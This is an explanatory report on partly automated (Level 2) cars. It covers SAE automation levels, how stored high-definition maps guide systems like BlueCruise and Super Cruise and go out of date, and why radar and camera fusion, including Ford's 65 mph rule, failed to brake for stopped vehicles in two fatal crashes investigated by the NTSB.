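# Why Partly Automated Cars Still Need a Human Driver: Stored Road Maps, Overreliance and Fading Attention

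## What the car does and what is left to the driver

Partial driving automation, a feature of many new cars, steers and controls speed at the same time while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. Ford calls its version BlueCruise, and BMW, General Motors, Tesla and other carmakers sell their own. On a suitable highway, the system can keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead for long stretches, with no foot on the pedals and sometimes no hand on the wheel. The person in the seat is still the driver and is responsible for what the car does.

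A partly automated car controls steering and speed, and the driver is responsible for everything else, including detecting hazards and failures of the automation, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on two collisions. The driver has to watch the road, as in an ordinary car, and also work out whether the car has reacted to what is on it.

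### Who does what at each level

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers mostly call J3016, sets out a scale from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation).

Understanding the scale requires dividing driving into separate tasks. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a technically equivalent text that SAE issued jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines driving as all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, excluding decisions such as where to go and when. Most of this work consists of steering, controlling speed, watching for hazards, and responding to them.

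| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | When the system can't go on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | No sustained automation to replace | Ordinary car, perhaps with emergency braking |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver, at once | Adaptive cruise control alone |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver, at once | Cruise control plus lane centring on a highway |
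| 3 | System | System | Driver, on request | Traffic-jam feature on a freeway |
| 4 | System | System | System | Driverless taxi within one city |
| 5 | System | System | System | None so far |

Although the Level 2 row lists "driver", a Level 2 car does detect other vehicles and slows for many of them. But a system can miss some objects, react badly to others and still qualify as Level 2, because the scale makes the driver responsible for catching the system's mistakes.

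Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. One of ISO/SAE's examples is a Level 3 feature that works only in dense traffic on freeways with controlled access. When the traffic clears, the car is outside that domain and a person must drive. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, uses Waymo's driverless taxis as the example of Level 4. Level 5 would have no such restriction, and a guide to the scale in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, reports that no system had reached it by early 2026.

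A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 0 on a side street and at Level 2 ten minutes later. The largest step on the scale is from Level 2 to Level 3. Features up to Level 2 support a driver, whereas a system at Level 3 or above does all the driving while it is on. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the chair of the J3016 committee said that SAE had wanted a very clear division there, and that no "Level 2-Plus" exists.

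The industry uses the "L2+" label regardless. Computer Weekly's *Road to higher vehicle automation accelerates* reports an analyst's count of up to eight million new cars with such systems in 2025. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) looked at how drivers, carmakers and policymakers use J3016. They found a gap between what the scale makes clear and what these groups understand, though they doubt that a clearly better scale would be easy to devise.

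The April 2021 edition of SAE International's J3016 is still current. In July 2026 a standards shop listed it as the most recent, and the NTSB cited it in March 2026. A revision of the joint ISO/SAE version has been under way since August 2023. The standard is voluntary, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has adopted its terms for all its publications and regulatory actions.

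### What "semi-automatic" means, and where the hands go

People call these cars semi-automatic, semi-autonomous or self-driving, but ISO/SAE list "autonomous" and "self-driving" among terms to avoid. In this report, "semi-automatic" mainly means Level 2, much as "semi-autonomous" does in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026).

Level 2 is also the level that ordinary buyers are most likely to find in a car that steers for them. Berg Insight (2025), a market analyst, estimates that 28.1% of new cars sold worldwide in 2024 had it and forecasts 51.2% for 2030. For the United States, *2024 Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), from PARTS, a partnership of NHTSA and carmakers, tracks 14 features through model year 2023. Collision Repair Mag reports that 68% of vehicles from that year had adaptive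 cruise control, 54% had lane centring, and 34% had "active driving assistance", the trade's name for steering and speed control working together. Mukherjee and colleagues repeat two much higher published shares for the US in 2022, 46.5% and 85%, which are unlikely to measure the same thing. All of these figures describe what cars are equipped with, so they are weak evidence of how many miles people drive with the features switched on.

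Level 2 systems differ in what they ask of the driver's hands:

- A hands-on system requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel.
- A hands-free system lets go of that requirement on certain roads, but the driver's eyes must stay on the road.
- An eyes-off system lets the driver look elsewhere until the car calls for help, and that makes it Level 3.

Taking one's hands off the wheel does not change who is driving, though popular guides blur this. Kommersant's guide labels Level 2 "hands off" and Level 3 "eyes off", but many Level 2 cars require hands on the wheel, and BlueCruise has both hands-on and hands-free modes at Level 2.

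Carmakers are adding more functions to Level 2 systems. S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes a BMW system that allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h and changes lane once the driver confirms the move with a glance. It costs a fraction of the price of BMW's earlier Level 3 option. Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a Hungarian motoring report, describes United Nations rules of January 2026 that allow a Level 2 car to start a lane change or overtaking manoeuvre by itself. If the manoeuvre causes a crash, the driver bears the consequences. A Level 3 system lets the driver read a message while a Level 2 system does not, but Mukherjee and colleagues quote NHTSA guidance that a good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system doing the same thing may look alike to the average driver.

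### The functions inside a Level 2 car

The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in both crashes the NTSB investigated, is a fairly typical partly automated car. It has five radar units, a forward camera behind the windscreen, a second camera aimed at the driver, satellite positioning with a stored map, and a sensor that measures the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. Several separate functions share this equipment.

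Adaptive cruise control controls the car's speed. The driver sets a cruising speed and a following distance, and the car slows behind slower traffic and speeds up again when the road ahead is clear. Ford warns in its manual that the feature "is not a crash warning or avoidance system".

Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of its lane, using the lane lines that the camera detects. The similarly named lane keeping assistance only nudges the car back when it drifts. A car is Level 2 when adaptive cruise control and lane centring run together.

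Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes hard when it predicts an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted enough. SAE International does not count it towards a car's level of automation because it acts only for a moment, so even a Level 0 car can have it. In the Mach-E, a driver could switch it off after starting the car and still use BlueCruise, so it was not guaranteed to be on while BlueCruise was in use.

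The stored map records the shape of the road, its signs and large structures such as overpasses. It also helps determine where hands-free driving is available, a restriction known as geofencing. Because the system still needs a person, driver monitoring uses eye gaze, head position or grip on the wheel to estimate whether the driver is paying attention, and warns them if not.

### One trip on the highway

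Suppose a driver joins a highway in a car much like the Mach-E. On the slip road, the driver does all four parts of the job. The car can brake by itself in an emergency, but it is still at Level 0.

After merging, the driver chooses a speed and a gap and switches the system on. The car is on a stretch of road that the map marks as approved, the camera detects the lane lines, and the instrument panel shows hands-free mode. The car now steers and controls its speed. The driver still has to watch the road and respond to what happens, and now also has to check on the car.

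When a truck ahead is going slower than the set speed, the car slows down and follows it. The driver should still notice the truck and check that the car is slowing, because until the car starts to slow, the driver can't feel whether it has detected the truck.

The driver decides whether to overtake. Depending on the model, the driver steers into the next lane by hand, signals and lets the car change lanes, or confirms a lane change that the car has proposed. In each case the driver has to check the mirrors and judge whether somebody is coming up fast in the next lane.

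When the car reaches roadworks with a lower speed limit, the driver still has to slow down properly and notice if a worker steps past the cones. The Mach-E's cruise control can take the speed limit from the map and from signs that the camera reads, and it uses the camera's reading when the two disagree. However, the NTSB found that Ford's system allowed cruising at up to 20 mph above the posted limit and let drivers stay hands-free in work zones.

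The automation may or may not brake for a car stalled in the lane ahead, so the driver has to act without waiting to find out.

The approved stretch ends near the exit, and the car uses a message and a chime to tell the driver to take the wheel. For the last mile, the car may keep steering while the driver's hands are on the wheel, which is still Level 2. The driver then switches the system off and does all the driving again, steering onto the ramp and braking for the bend.

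### Takeover requests and silent failures

The chime near the exit was a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control. If the car had driven on towards the stalled vehicle without braking or warning, that would have been a silent failure, which the driver has to notice on their own.

A Level 3 system depends on takeover requests because its driver may be looking at something else. In ISO/SAE's illustration, the system fails or leaves its domain and the person takes over; if the person does not, the car falls back on a measure such as stopping in its lane. Level 2 cars also issue warnings, which are often useful, but there is no assurance that a warning will come. According to Simmons Wavelength, the driver's role at Level 1 includes supervising the system, intervening as necessary, and taking over the entire driving task immediately whenever required. The same duties apply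 at Level 2, whether or not the car gives a warning.

Better warnings can make up for some failures. Software can detect fading lane lines or the approaching end of a map's approved section, sometimes well ahead. Unrecognised obstacles are harder. A system that has not identified a stalled car as a hazard will not brake for it, though it may still warn the driver if its threshold for warning is lower. On the Mach-E, forward collision warning can respond to a moving object that only the radar has detected, whereas emergency braking needs radar and camera data combined. Such a warning helps with some misses, but not when an object falls below both thresholds, and it is of little use if it sounds only a second before impact.

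In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode ran into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people in total. The NTSB found that neither the system nor the driver braked or steered in the moments before either impact.

Under J3016, both of those drivers still had the role of driver, even though they were not carrying it out. SAE International defines roles by what a system's design expects of people, regardless of what they actually do, and states that a driver who stops monitoring the road under adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. This is sensible for a classification, which has to sort systems before anyone has driven them. But it means that "Level 2" rests on an assumption about how the driver will behave and is not evidence that the driver will behave that way. ISO has since addressed the driver's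 part in a separate specification on driver readiness at Level 2, which Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* dates to October 2025.

A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, usually very smoothly. The driver must notice the rare event that the car mishandles, perhaps after an hour in which nothing went wrong, and act in the seconds that remain. The assumption that people can do this reliably needs testing against how they behave.

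## How a stored road map guides the car and what it cannot contain

A high-definition map is a stored map that records the road lane by lane. A mapping company makes it before the drive, and the carmaker loads it into the car. Two widely used systems, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' (GM's) Super Cruise, need such a map for hands-free driving. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's customers drove that distance in the system's first five years. GM says Super Cruise is compatible with over 600,000 miles of road in the US and Canada.

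The map describes road the car has not reached yet, such as the far side of a bend. It also limits hands-free driving to roads that have passed a check in advance. But it shows the road as it was when surveyed, without traffic, so the sensors and the driver have to deal with whatever has changed since.

### From the survey to the car

GM's *On the job* (2025), a company profile of one of its map managers, describes how GM and its supplier, Dynamic Map Platform, make maps for Super Cruise. The supplier scans the roads with survey-grade lidar, which measures the distance to surfaces with laser light, and turns the scans into a base map. GM then calculates the curvature of the roads and compresses the data into a format the car's computers can read. Next, a software tool checks the whole map and deletes roads and lanes that do not meet Super Cruise's requirements, for example because they have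 too many traffic signals close together. GM sends the resulting map to its cars over the air.

The season affects the survey. Automotive Dive reports that GM maps northern regions in summer, to avoid snow, and southern ones in winter.

GM TechLink's *Updating the Super Cruise Digital Map Module*, a service note for dealers, describes how the 2018 Cadillac CT6 receives map updates. A module in the boot stores the map on two 8 GB drives. Every six hours, it checks for a new version and downloads any it finds, and the driver can't refuse the update. If the map goes seven months without an update, Super Cruise switches itself off and a dashboard message directs the owner to a dealer. GM may have changed these rules for newer cars. According to InsideEVs, GM said in 2024 that the average eligible car would have new roads on its map within about a month of their appearing on GM's website. InsideEVs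 added that three models, including the CT6, would not get that year's expansion.

Checking for updates four times a day shortens only the last of these delays. A car can install a new file within hours of its release and still be using a lidar scan from the previous summer. GM's profile gives no interval for repeat surveys, so outsiders can't easily tell how old the underlying data is for any particular stretch of road.

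### What the map stores

High-definition maps have several layers. *SceneEdited* (2025), which presents a dataset for research on map updating, distinguishes a point-cloud map from a vector map. The point-cloud map is a set of measured points that shows the height of the ground and the shape of the surroundings. The vector map consists of labeled lines and outlines, such as the edge of a lane.

The vector layer is more useful for planning a path, and its contents vary between maps. In *Trust, but Verify* (2021), Lambert and Hays released maps from a fleet of self-driving test cars. Every lane segment in these maps has a left and a right boundary, and each boundary is labeled with its type of marking or as unpainted. The maps Waymo has published for researchers also include speed limits, speed bumps and stop signs, and show which lanes each stop sign applies to.

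*PGU-Decoder* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amap, the mapping business of the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts a map's contents into geometry, topology and attributes. Geometry is where the lines run, topology is which road or lane connects to which, and attributes are the rules, such as whether a car may cross a given line. The paper treats this crossing rule as critical for safety, since an error there could send a car over a boundary into somewhere it shouldn't drive.

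All this takes up little room. *RoadMap*, a system tested on an urban block in Shanghai, needed an average of 36 KB per kilometre for its compressed map (2021). At that rate, the 160,000 miles of highway that GM had scanned by 2017 would take up roughly 9 GB and fit on the CT6's two drives. GM's map has different contents, so this is only a rough guide to its size.

### Finding the car on the map

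A map of the lanes is of little use until the car has worked out which lane it is in, a step called localisation. Satellite positioning gives a first estimate, but this may be out by a few metres, and a US highway lane is only about 3.7 metres wide. The car therefore compares what its sensors detect with the map's record of the area and corrects the estimate until the two match.

Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RTMap*, describe one way to do this with cameras. Their software detects lane lines, road edges and crossings, pairs each detected point with a point on the stored map, and looks for the position and heading that bring the pairs closest together. In simplified form, it finds the position T that minimises

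Σ |T·mᵢ − pᵢ|² / σᵢ²

where mᵢ is a detected point, pᵢ is its partner on the map and σᵢ is the uncertainty about the pair. Dividing by the uncertainty gives a crisp lane line more weight than a blurred one.

On the data Lambert and Hays had released, the average error was about 0.13 metres sideways and 0.63 metres lengthways. The larger lengthways error makes sense because a straight lane line looks much the same along its length. Sliding the map forward by half a metre hardly affects the match, but sliding it sideways by the same amount spoils it.

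Outdated map entries can disturb localisation, the car's estimate of its own position, as well as its picture of the road. When Du and colleagues let their software match against everything on the stored map, including items that no longer existed, the average sideways error rose from 0.125 to 0.163 metres. That increase of about four centimetres is too small to put a car in the wrong lane.

Super Cruise locates the car using corrected satellite positioning and map data, while a camera detects the lane markings that help it steer, according to GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*. According to GM's profile, the driver may let go of the wheel only when the map and sensors agree. A repainted lane could cause a mismatch, and the driver would then have to steer again.

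### Permission to go hands-free

Ford allows hands-free driving only on approved highways, which it calls Blue Zones. The NTSB describes these as limited-access highways, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps, with detailed mapping and with lane widths and curves within set limits. The car must also detect lane markings on both sides and be centred between them. The driver must be looking ahead and must have hands on the wheel when activating the system.

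This restriction is the strongest argument for maps in a Level 2 car. Some drivers will ignore or never read a manual's instruction to use a feature only on motorways, but geofencing stops them from using it elsewhere. In 2017, after investigating a crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six carmakers to build in safeguards that would stop drivers from using partial automation in conditions it wasn't designed for. Ford had no partly automated cars at the time. When the agency later examined Ford's BlueCruise, it called the Blue Zone restriction "a beneficial safety implementation".

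The investigators were judging a design and did not measure how many crashes the restriction prevents, but their reasoning is sound. Limited-access highways have no cross traffic and few pedestrians, so keeping the system on them avoids whole types of situations that it might handle badly.

Ford weakens the geofence's protection by applying it only to the hands-free mode. A driver who leaves a Blue Zone can still let the car steer if the lane markings are suitable and the driver keeps hold of the wheel. This hands-required mode also has a higher top speed, 113 mph compared with 80 mph in the hands-free mode. The NTSB noted that these looser limits could allow drivers to switch the system on in unsuitable places, though they played no part in the two crashes.

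The other weakness of a geofence is that it depends on criteria the carmaker can change. On the 2018 CT6, the map confined Super Cruise to divided freeways with entry and exit ramps. GM has since added undivided highways, including long sections of Route 66 and the Pacific Coast Highway. Perhaps the system has improved enough to justify this, but the approved roads now include ones the original geofence excluded, where oncoming traffic passes a few feet away.

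### Anticipating curves and setting speed

A stored map can help a car slow down in time for a bend. The curvature of a bend is one divided by its radius, and a car going round it at speed v accelerates sideways at v² times the curvature. Suppose the carmaker wants to keep this acceleration to no more than 2 m/s² for comfort, and the bend has a radius of 250 metres. The highest comfortable speed is then the square root of 2 × 250, which is about 22 m/s or 50 mph. A car arriving at 70 mph and slowing gently, at 1.5 m/s², has to start braking about 160 metres before the bend.

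*Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping Using a Dissimilarity Measure* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) reports that front cameras in practice recognise signs and similar landmarks up to about 100 metres away. If the camera could measure a bend's curvature only within that distance, the car would have to brake harder or enter the bend too fast. The stored map already contains the curvature, so the car can start slowing at the right point, even in the dark or behind a truck that blocks the camera's view.

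The Mach-E uses the speed limit stored in its map only as a fallback when its camera has not read a sign. This is sensible, because a sign beside the road today is better evidence than a record from the last survey. However, Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues take it as typical that a camera misses around 10% of signs and recognises the type correctly 95% of the time. If the camera misses a sign showing a new limit, the car has no reading that conflicts with the map, so it presumably keeps using the older limit.

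### What is missing, and for how long

The things a map leaves out are easiest to sort by how long they last. A rebuilt junction or a repainted lane stays in place for months or years, a work zone for days or weeks, and a stalled car or a fallen ladder for minutes.

The benefit of faster map updates depends on how long a change on the road takes to appear on the car's map, compared with how long the change lasts. If the delay is a tenth of the time the change lasts, the map is wrong about it for a tenth of that time. If the delay is longer than the change lasts, the map never shows the change while it is in place. The table shows the results for three hypothetical durations.

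| Change on the road | How long it lasts | Share of that time missing from the map, with a delay of one month | One day | One hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt lane | 2 years | 4% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| Work zone | 10 days | 100% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Stalled car | 20 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going from monthly to daily updates changes the picture completely for a work zone. For the stalled car, even hourly updates make no difference.

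### Lanes rebuilt since the survey

Some invented figures allow a rough estimate of how often a driver might meet a lasting change that the map lacks. Suppose a highway undergoes 0.01 changes per kilometre per year, or an average of one change a year over a 100 km stretch. The driver's route is 50 km long, and the map is an eighth of a year old on average, as it would be if a fresh and accurate map arrived every three months.

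The expected number of unrecorded changes on the route is 0.01 × 50 × 1/8 = 0.0625. If changes occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−0.0625) ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. A map one week old would bring the chance down to about 1%. With a map seven months old, the age at which the CT6 switched Super Cruise off, it would be about 25%.

How often roads change matters as much as the map's age, and the best public figures on this come from city streets. Lambert and Hays divided six American cities into squares of 30 by 30 metres and used five months of fleet data to count the squares where lane layout or pedestrian crossings changed. About 7 squares in 1,000 changed in Pittsburgh, and 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. A kilometre of road crosses about 33 squares, so Pittsburgh's rate is roughly 0.5 changed squares per kilometre per year. That is about fifty times the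 invented highway rate of 0.01, although repainting one long street can alter many squares at once. Lambert and Hays state that their figures do not apply to highways, where the true rate could be well above or below the invented one.

Few of these changes would be dangerous in a Level 2 car. If road workers have moved the lane lines half a metre, the camera can still detect the new paint. But Lambert and Hays warn that software that prioritises the map over the sensors could make "confident but incorrect assumptions". The driver cannot tell how old the map is for the next bend, which is one reason to keep watching the road even on a route the car has handled well many times.

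### How well software spots a change

A car that could detect when its map is out of date would be safer and could report the change for everyone else, but detecting these changes has turned out to be difficult. For *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays assembled the first public dataset of real map changes, with 1,043 recordings averaging 54 seconds, over 200 of them containing a change. They trained neural networks to detect whether the view from the car matched a drawing of the stored map.

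Real changes were too scarce to train on, so Lambert and Hays made artificial ones by deleting crossings from accurate maps, adding bike lanes or altering the paint. Their main model reached a mean accuracy of 72.3% on real changes, where guessing would give 50%. Mean accuracy here averages the share of changed places the model flagged and the share of unchanged places it correctly passed. The same model had scored 84% in validation, and Lambert and Hays took the drop as a warning against testing only on changes that resemble the artificial ones. A variant trained with some of its inputs randomly withheld reached 73.4%.

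Accuracy of that order is much less useful than it sounds, because changes are so rare. Lambert and Hays estimated that about one in 18,000 of the squares a car met in their cities had changed. Their best variant flagged 72% of changed places but also raised a false alarm at 26% of unchanged ones. Applied to each square separately over 18,000 squares, or some 540 km of driving, it would probably catch the one real change but would also give around 4,700 false alarms, about one every 115 metres. This overstates the problem, because real software would combine many views of a place before raising an alarm, but Lambert and Hays concluded that such a model was still far from accurate enough to use in a vehicle.

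Later work has not clearly closed that gap. On the same dataset, in a test limited to added and removed crossings, Du and colleagues reported a mean accuracy of 57.4% for RTMap, against 54.1% for Lambert and Hays's method. The scores are lower than in the original paper because the test was different, so the two sets can't be compared directly. RTMap flagged only 48.9% of the changed cases. The results are also a poor guide to performance on freeways, which have no crossings.

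The three-dimensional layer has been tested even less. *SceneEdited* describes its dataset as the first city-scale one for correcting a point-cloud map from ordinary images, and reports finding no earlier dataset that allowed controlled tests of such corrections.

### Pooling reports from many cars

One car's mistakes matter less if many cars report on the same place. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues at Renault and the University of Technology of Compiègne describe how such a system would work for traffic signs. Each car compares the signs it detects with its own map. When one car reports a difference, a central server sends a "job request" for observations to every car that enters the area. The server groups nearby detections of the same type of sign and estimates the sign's most likely position. The request stays open until the new entry reaches a set quality, and then the server sends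 the corrected map to all the cars.

A simulation tested the idea with fleets of 5 to 50 vehicles, generated from one real drive by a Renault test car and following roughly the same route. Each simulated car misses signs at random, but real misses often have a common cause. A sign behind an overgrown tree is hidden from every car, so adding cars would help less than the simulation implies.

Carmakers are also trying to map lanes from fleet data. In *ARETE*, Fritz, Lagamtzis and colleagues (2026) at Mercedes-Benz turn the recorded paths of many vehicles into an image and train a neural network to draw each lane's centre line and edges from it. This approach is appealing because ordinary cars use a highway all day, whereas a lidar survey has to be planned and paid for.

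Amap's map updates may be the fastest in commercial use. Ning and colleagues report that their software moved road-network updates from weekly to hourly, in a system that covers more than 360 Chinese cities and 16 million kilometres of road. By the company's own figures, the software scored above 98% for quality on the three tasks measured and cut the cost of manual checking by 95%. It works out details such as where lanes merge and which areas a car may drive on, using road and lane shapes supplied by earlier stages of the process. The map can therefore change every hour, but a new lane won't appear on it until a vehicle has recorded that lane.

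### Work zones

Work zones are harder to map than rebuilt lanes because they come and go before many maps are updated, and because crews rearrange them. Fortune (2017) reported that Cadillac would monitor construction zones and regularly re-map them with lidar trucks. This is practical for a two-year bridge project but much less so for three nights of resurfacing.

A cheaper way is to have the road authority report its own work. GM found that every state transportation department described roadworks in its own terms, so it worked with the US Department of Transportation on a common format. By GM's account, over half of the state departments had adopted it by 2025. A feed like this could put a work zone on the map the day it opens if the crew follows its plans, but it will not show a cone that has been knocked into the lane.

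Lambert and Hays deliberately left temporary changes out of their dataset. They argued that the car's object detection handles cones, barriers and closed lanes better than its map does, and this seems right for the exact layout of a work zone. The map could still record that a work zone is ahead, so that the car could slow down or require more of the driver.

BlueCruise on the Mach-E did neither, although a closed or narrowed lane would usually restrict hands-free driving, according to the NTSB. The car's map listed the usual 55 mph limit at the site of the Philadelphia crash, while work zone signs showed 45 mph.

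### Stopped vehicles and debris

Suppose a car breaks down in the middle lane and stays there for twenty minutes. Under the process that Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues describe, a passing car would have to detect and report it, other cars would have to confirm the report, and the server would have to send out a corrected map, all before the tow truck arrives. Waiting for confirmation makes the map more reliable when the change is a new speed-limit sign, but it uses up the short time in which a report of a stalled car would be useful.

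Even if the process took only five minutes, the stalled car would be missing from the map for a quarter of its time in the lane, and on a busy highway hundreds of drivers would pass it in those five minutes. An alert sent directly from one car to the next would be faster than any map, but the first car to reach the obstacle would not get one, and neither would the car directly behind a vehicle that has just stopped.

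A stored map cannot show a car that stalled after the road was surveyed, however accurate the survey was. An accurate map can place a Mach-E within its lane and supply the curve of the road for the next mile. But on a Blue Zone highway, as on any other road, only the camera, the radar and the driver can detect that the lane is blocked.

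## Why the car may not brake for a stopped vehicle

A Level 2 car gets no help from the map in finding a stopped vehicle, so it has to use its radar and camera. At 75 mph it covers about 33.5 metres every second and would reach a stalled vehicle 150 metres ahead in about four and a half seconds. In that time, the radar has to receive an echo and the camera software has to recognise a vehicle. Another program then combines the two readings and estimates how likely it is that something solid is in the lane. The car warns the driver or brakes only if that estimate is high enough.

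If the process fails at any step, the driver may get no sign of it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Awareness to Intent*, a driving-simulator study of these silent failures, that they are probably more common at Level 2 than failures that come with a takeover request.

### What the radar measures

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, which gives the distance to whatever reflected them. It also measures how fast that object is getting closer, because the approach shifts the frequency of the echo. For a closing speed v and a wavelength λ, the shift is

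Δf = 2v / λ

Car radars commonly use a wavelength of about 4 mm. If the car is doing 75 mph and a truck ahead is doing 60, the gap closes at 15 mph and the echo's Doppler shift is about 3.4 kHz. The gap to anything stationary straight ahead closes at the full 75 mph, and the shift is about 17 kHz. The radar can easily separate these two echoes, even if they arrive from nearly the same direction, which is why adaptive cruise control follows moving traffic so well.

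A stalled car, a sign gantry, a bridge and a guardrail post all produce a shift of 17 kHz. The radar receives an echo from the stalled car, but the software can't use speed to distinguish it from the scenery, so it has to rely on direction, which radar measures less well.

Suppose a radar can place an echo only to within two degrees. At 150 metres, two degrees is about 5 metres, which is wider than a highway lane, so the echo could come from a car in the lane or a post on the shoulder. It could also come from an overpass, since one 5 metres above the road is less than two degrees above the horizontal at that distance. At 50 metres the overpass is nearly six degrees up and much easier to tell from a car, but at 75 mph the driver would have only a second and a half before hitting a stopped vehicle.

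### What the camera adds

A camera is much better at measuring direction, and its software can recognise a vehicle by its shape. But a distant car makes a small image. If a camera spreads a 50-degree view over 2,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide appears about 27 pixels wide at 150 metres.

The software also has to work out that the car is stationary. One clue is how fast the car's image grows. The image of an object t seconds away widens by roughly 1/t of its width each second, so the 27-pixel car widens by about 6 pixels in the first second, or a fifth of a pixel per frame at 30 frames a second. The software needs many frames to measure such slow growth reliably.

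Darkness makes a stopped car harder to detect, especially if its lights are off. Another vehicle may also block the view. In both BlueCruise crashes, the vehicle ahead swerved around the stopped car moments before the Mach-E hit it.

### Combining the readings

Sensor fusion combines radar and camera data so that each sensor makes up for the other's weakness. The radar measures distance and closing speed, and the camera identifies the type of object and its lane. A bridge may return a strong radar echo, but it does not look like the back of a car, so requiring the two sensors to agree removes many false alarms.

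Automatic emergency braking on the Mach-E needs a high level of confidence from the radar and camera together, according to the NTSB, so both sensors have to detect a stopped car before the system brakes for it. If the camera misses the stopped car, the driver probably gets no warning either, because the radar can trigger one by itself only for moving objects.

Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes. Its reasons included high speed, darkness and nearby vehicles changing course. Ford described this as a limit of sensors across the industry. Ford was under investigation and had an interest in saying so, but later government tests of other cars give the claim some support.

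### Ford's 65 mph rule

Emergency braking is meant to be a last resort. Adaptive cruise control could start slowing the car earlier and more gently, as it does behind slower traffic, but on the 2022 Mach-E, Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph.

For this rule, the NTSB report defines a "stationary" vehicle as one that the sensors have never detected moving. The rule does not apply to a car that brakes to a halt within sensor range, but it does apply to a car that stalled before coming into range, even if the sensors detect it. The system can therefore respond differently to two cars stopped in the same place.

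Ford explained that the sensors may mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped vehicle, and that braking suddenly for no reason puts the surrounding traffic at risk. Its representatives added that at long range "there is a greater probability of an incorrect target selection", and said they believed the industry weighed the risk in the same way.

Range matters because gentle braking has to start early. A car slowing at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. From 75 mph, braking at a fairly firm 3 m/s² takes about 187 metres, whereas emergency braking at 8 m/s² takes about 70. To stop at the lower rate, adaptive cruise control would have to act while the stalled car was only about 22 pixels wide in the camera's image and the radar could not tell which lane it was in.

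This is a reasonable account of why the problem is hard, but it doesn't explain why Ford let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph. Many US interstates have a limit of 70 mph or more, so a driver can spend most of a trip above 65 mph without speeding. Above that speed, only emergency braking might stop the car for a vehicle that is already stopped, and Ford did not expect it to do so at night.

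Ford could instead have limited hands-free driving to 65 mph. This would have prevented hands-free driving at speeds where the cruise control, which the driver relies on constantly, does not respond to stopped vehicles. Below 65 mph, the cruise control still has to identify the vehicle as a hazard, and it may fail to slow during a sudden lane change. The NTSB recommended that the US Department of Transportation write guidelines for carmakers to set a maximum speed for partial automation based on what the whole system can do.

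### What the owner's manual told drivers

A driver could not have learned about the 65 mph rule from the Mach-E's manual, which gave a general warning about adaptive cruise control but did not mention that the function would ignore stationary vehicles above a certain speed.

The manual's description of emergency braking was more likely to mislead. It stated that the system could detect moving and stationary vehicles ahead at any speed from 3 mph to the car's maximum. It warned that detection was limited in some conditions, including for "vehicles at night without tail lights", but did not specifically discuss the difficulty with stationary vehicles. A careful reader could have concluded that the car, traveling at 75 mph, would probably brake for a stalled vehicle that had its lights on.

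Ford told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, and anyone who did so would not have needed to know about the rule. But drivers can't learn from such a general instruction which hazards the car handles worst. Their own experience won't help much either, because the car slows smoothly for moving traffic dozens of times on an ordinary trip.

### When the car brakes for nothing

Failing to brake for a stopped car can kill people, but braking at every uncertain detection would also be dangerous, because the car would sometimes make an emergency stop on a clear highway.

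A car braking at 8 m/s² loses about 18 mph every second. Suppose it starts at 70 mph with another vehicle one second, or 31 metres, behind. If the driver behind has not braked after two seconds, the car is travelling 36 mph slower than that vehicle and half the gap has gone.

Truck drivers have reported false stops of this kind. Land Line, a US trucking magazine, describes complaints that the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a curve set off the brakes. NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in their lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026.

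Eighteen complaints are weak evidence of how often this happens, and trucks brake differently from cars. But the triggers the drivers named are much like the ones Ford was worried about. A driver who has been through a few false stops may also switch off emergency braking, which the Mach-E allowed.

### Five false stops for each real one

Stopped cars in the lane, like changes to the map, are rare, so even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a car passes 5,000 harmless stationary objects, such as signs and bridges, over some months and meets one stopped car in its lane. If its software flags 99% of stopped cars and only 0.1% of harmless objects, it would average about five false alarms for each correct one.

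The expected number of false stops is 5,000 × 0.001 = 5, and the expected number of correct ones is 0.99. The chance that any given stop is justified is

0.99 / (0.99 + 5) ≈ 0.165

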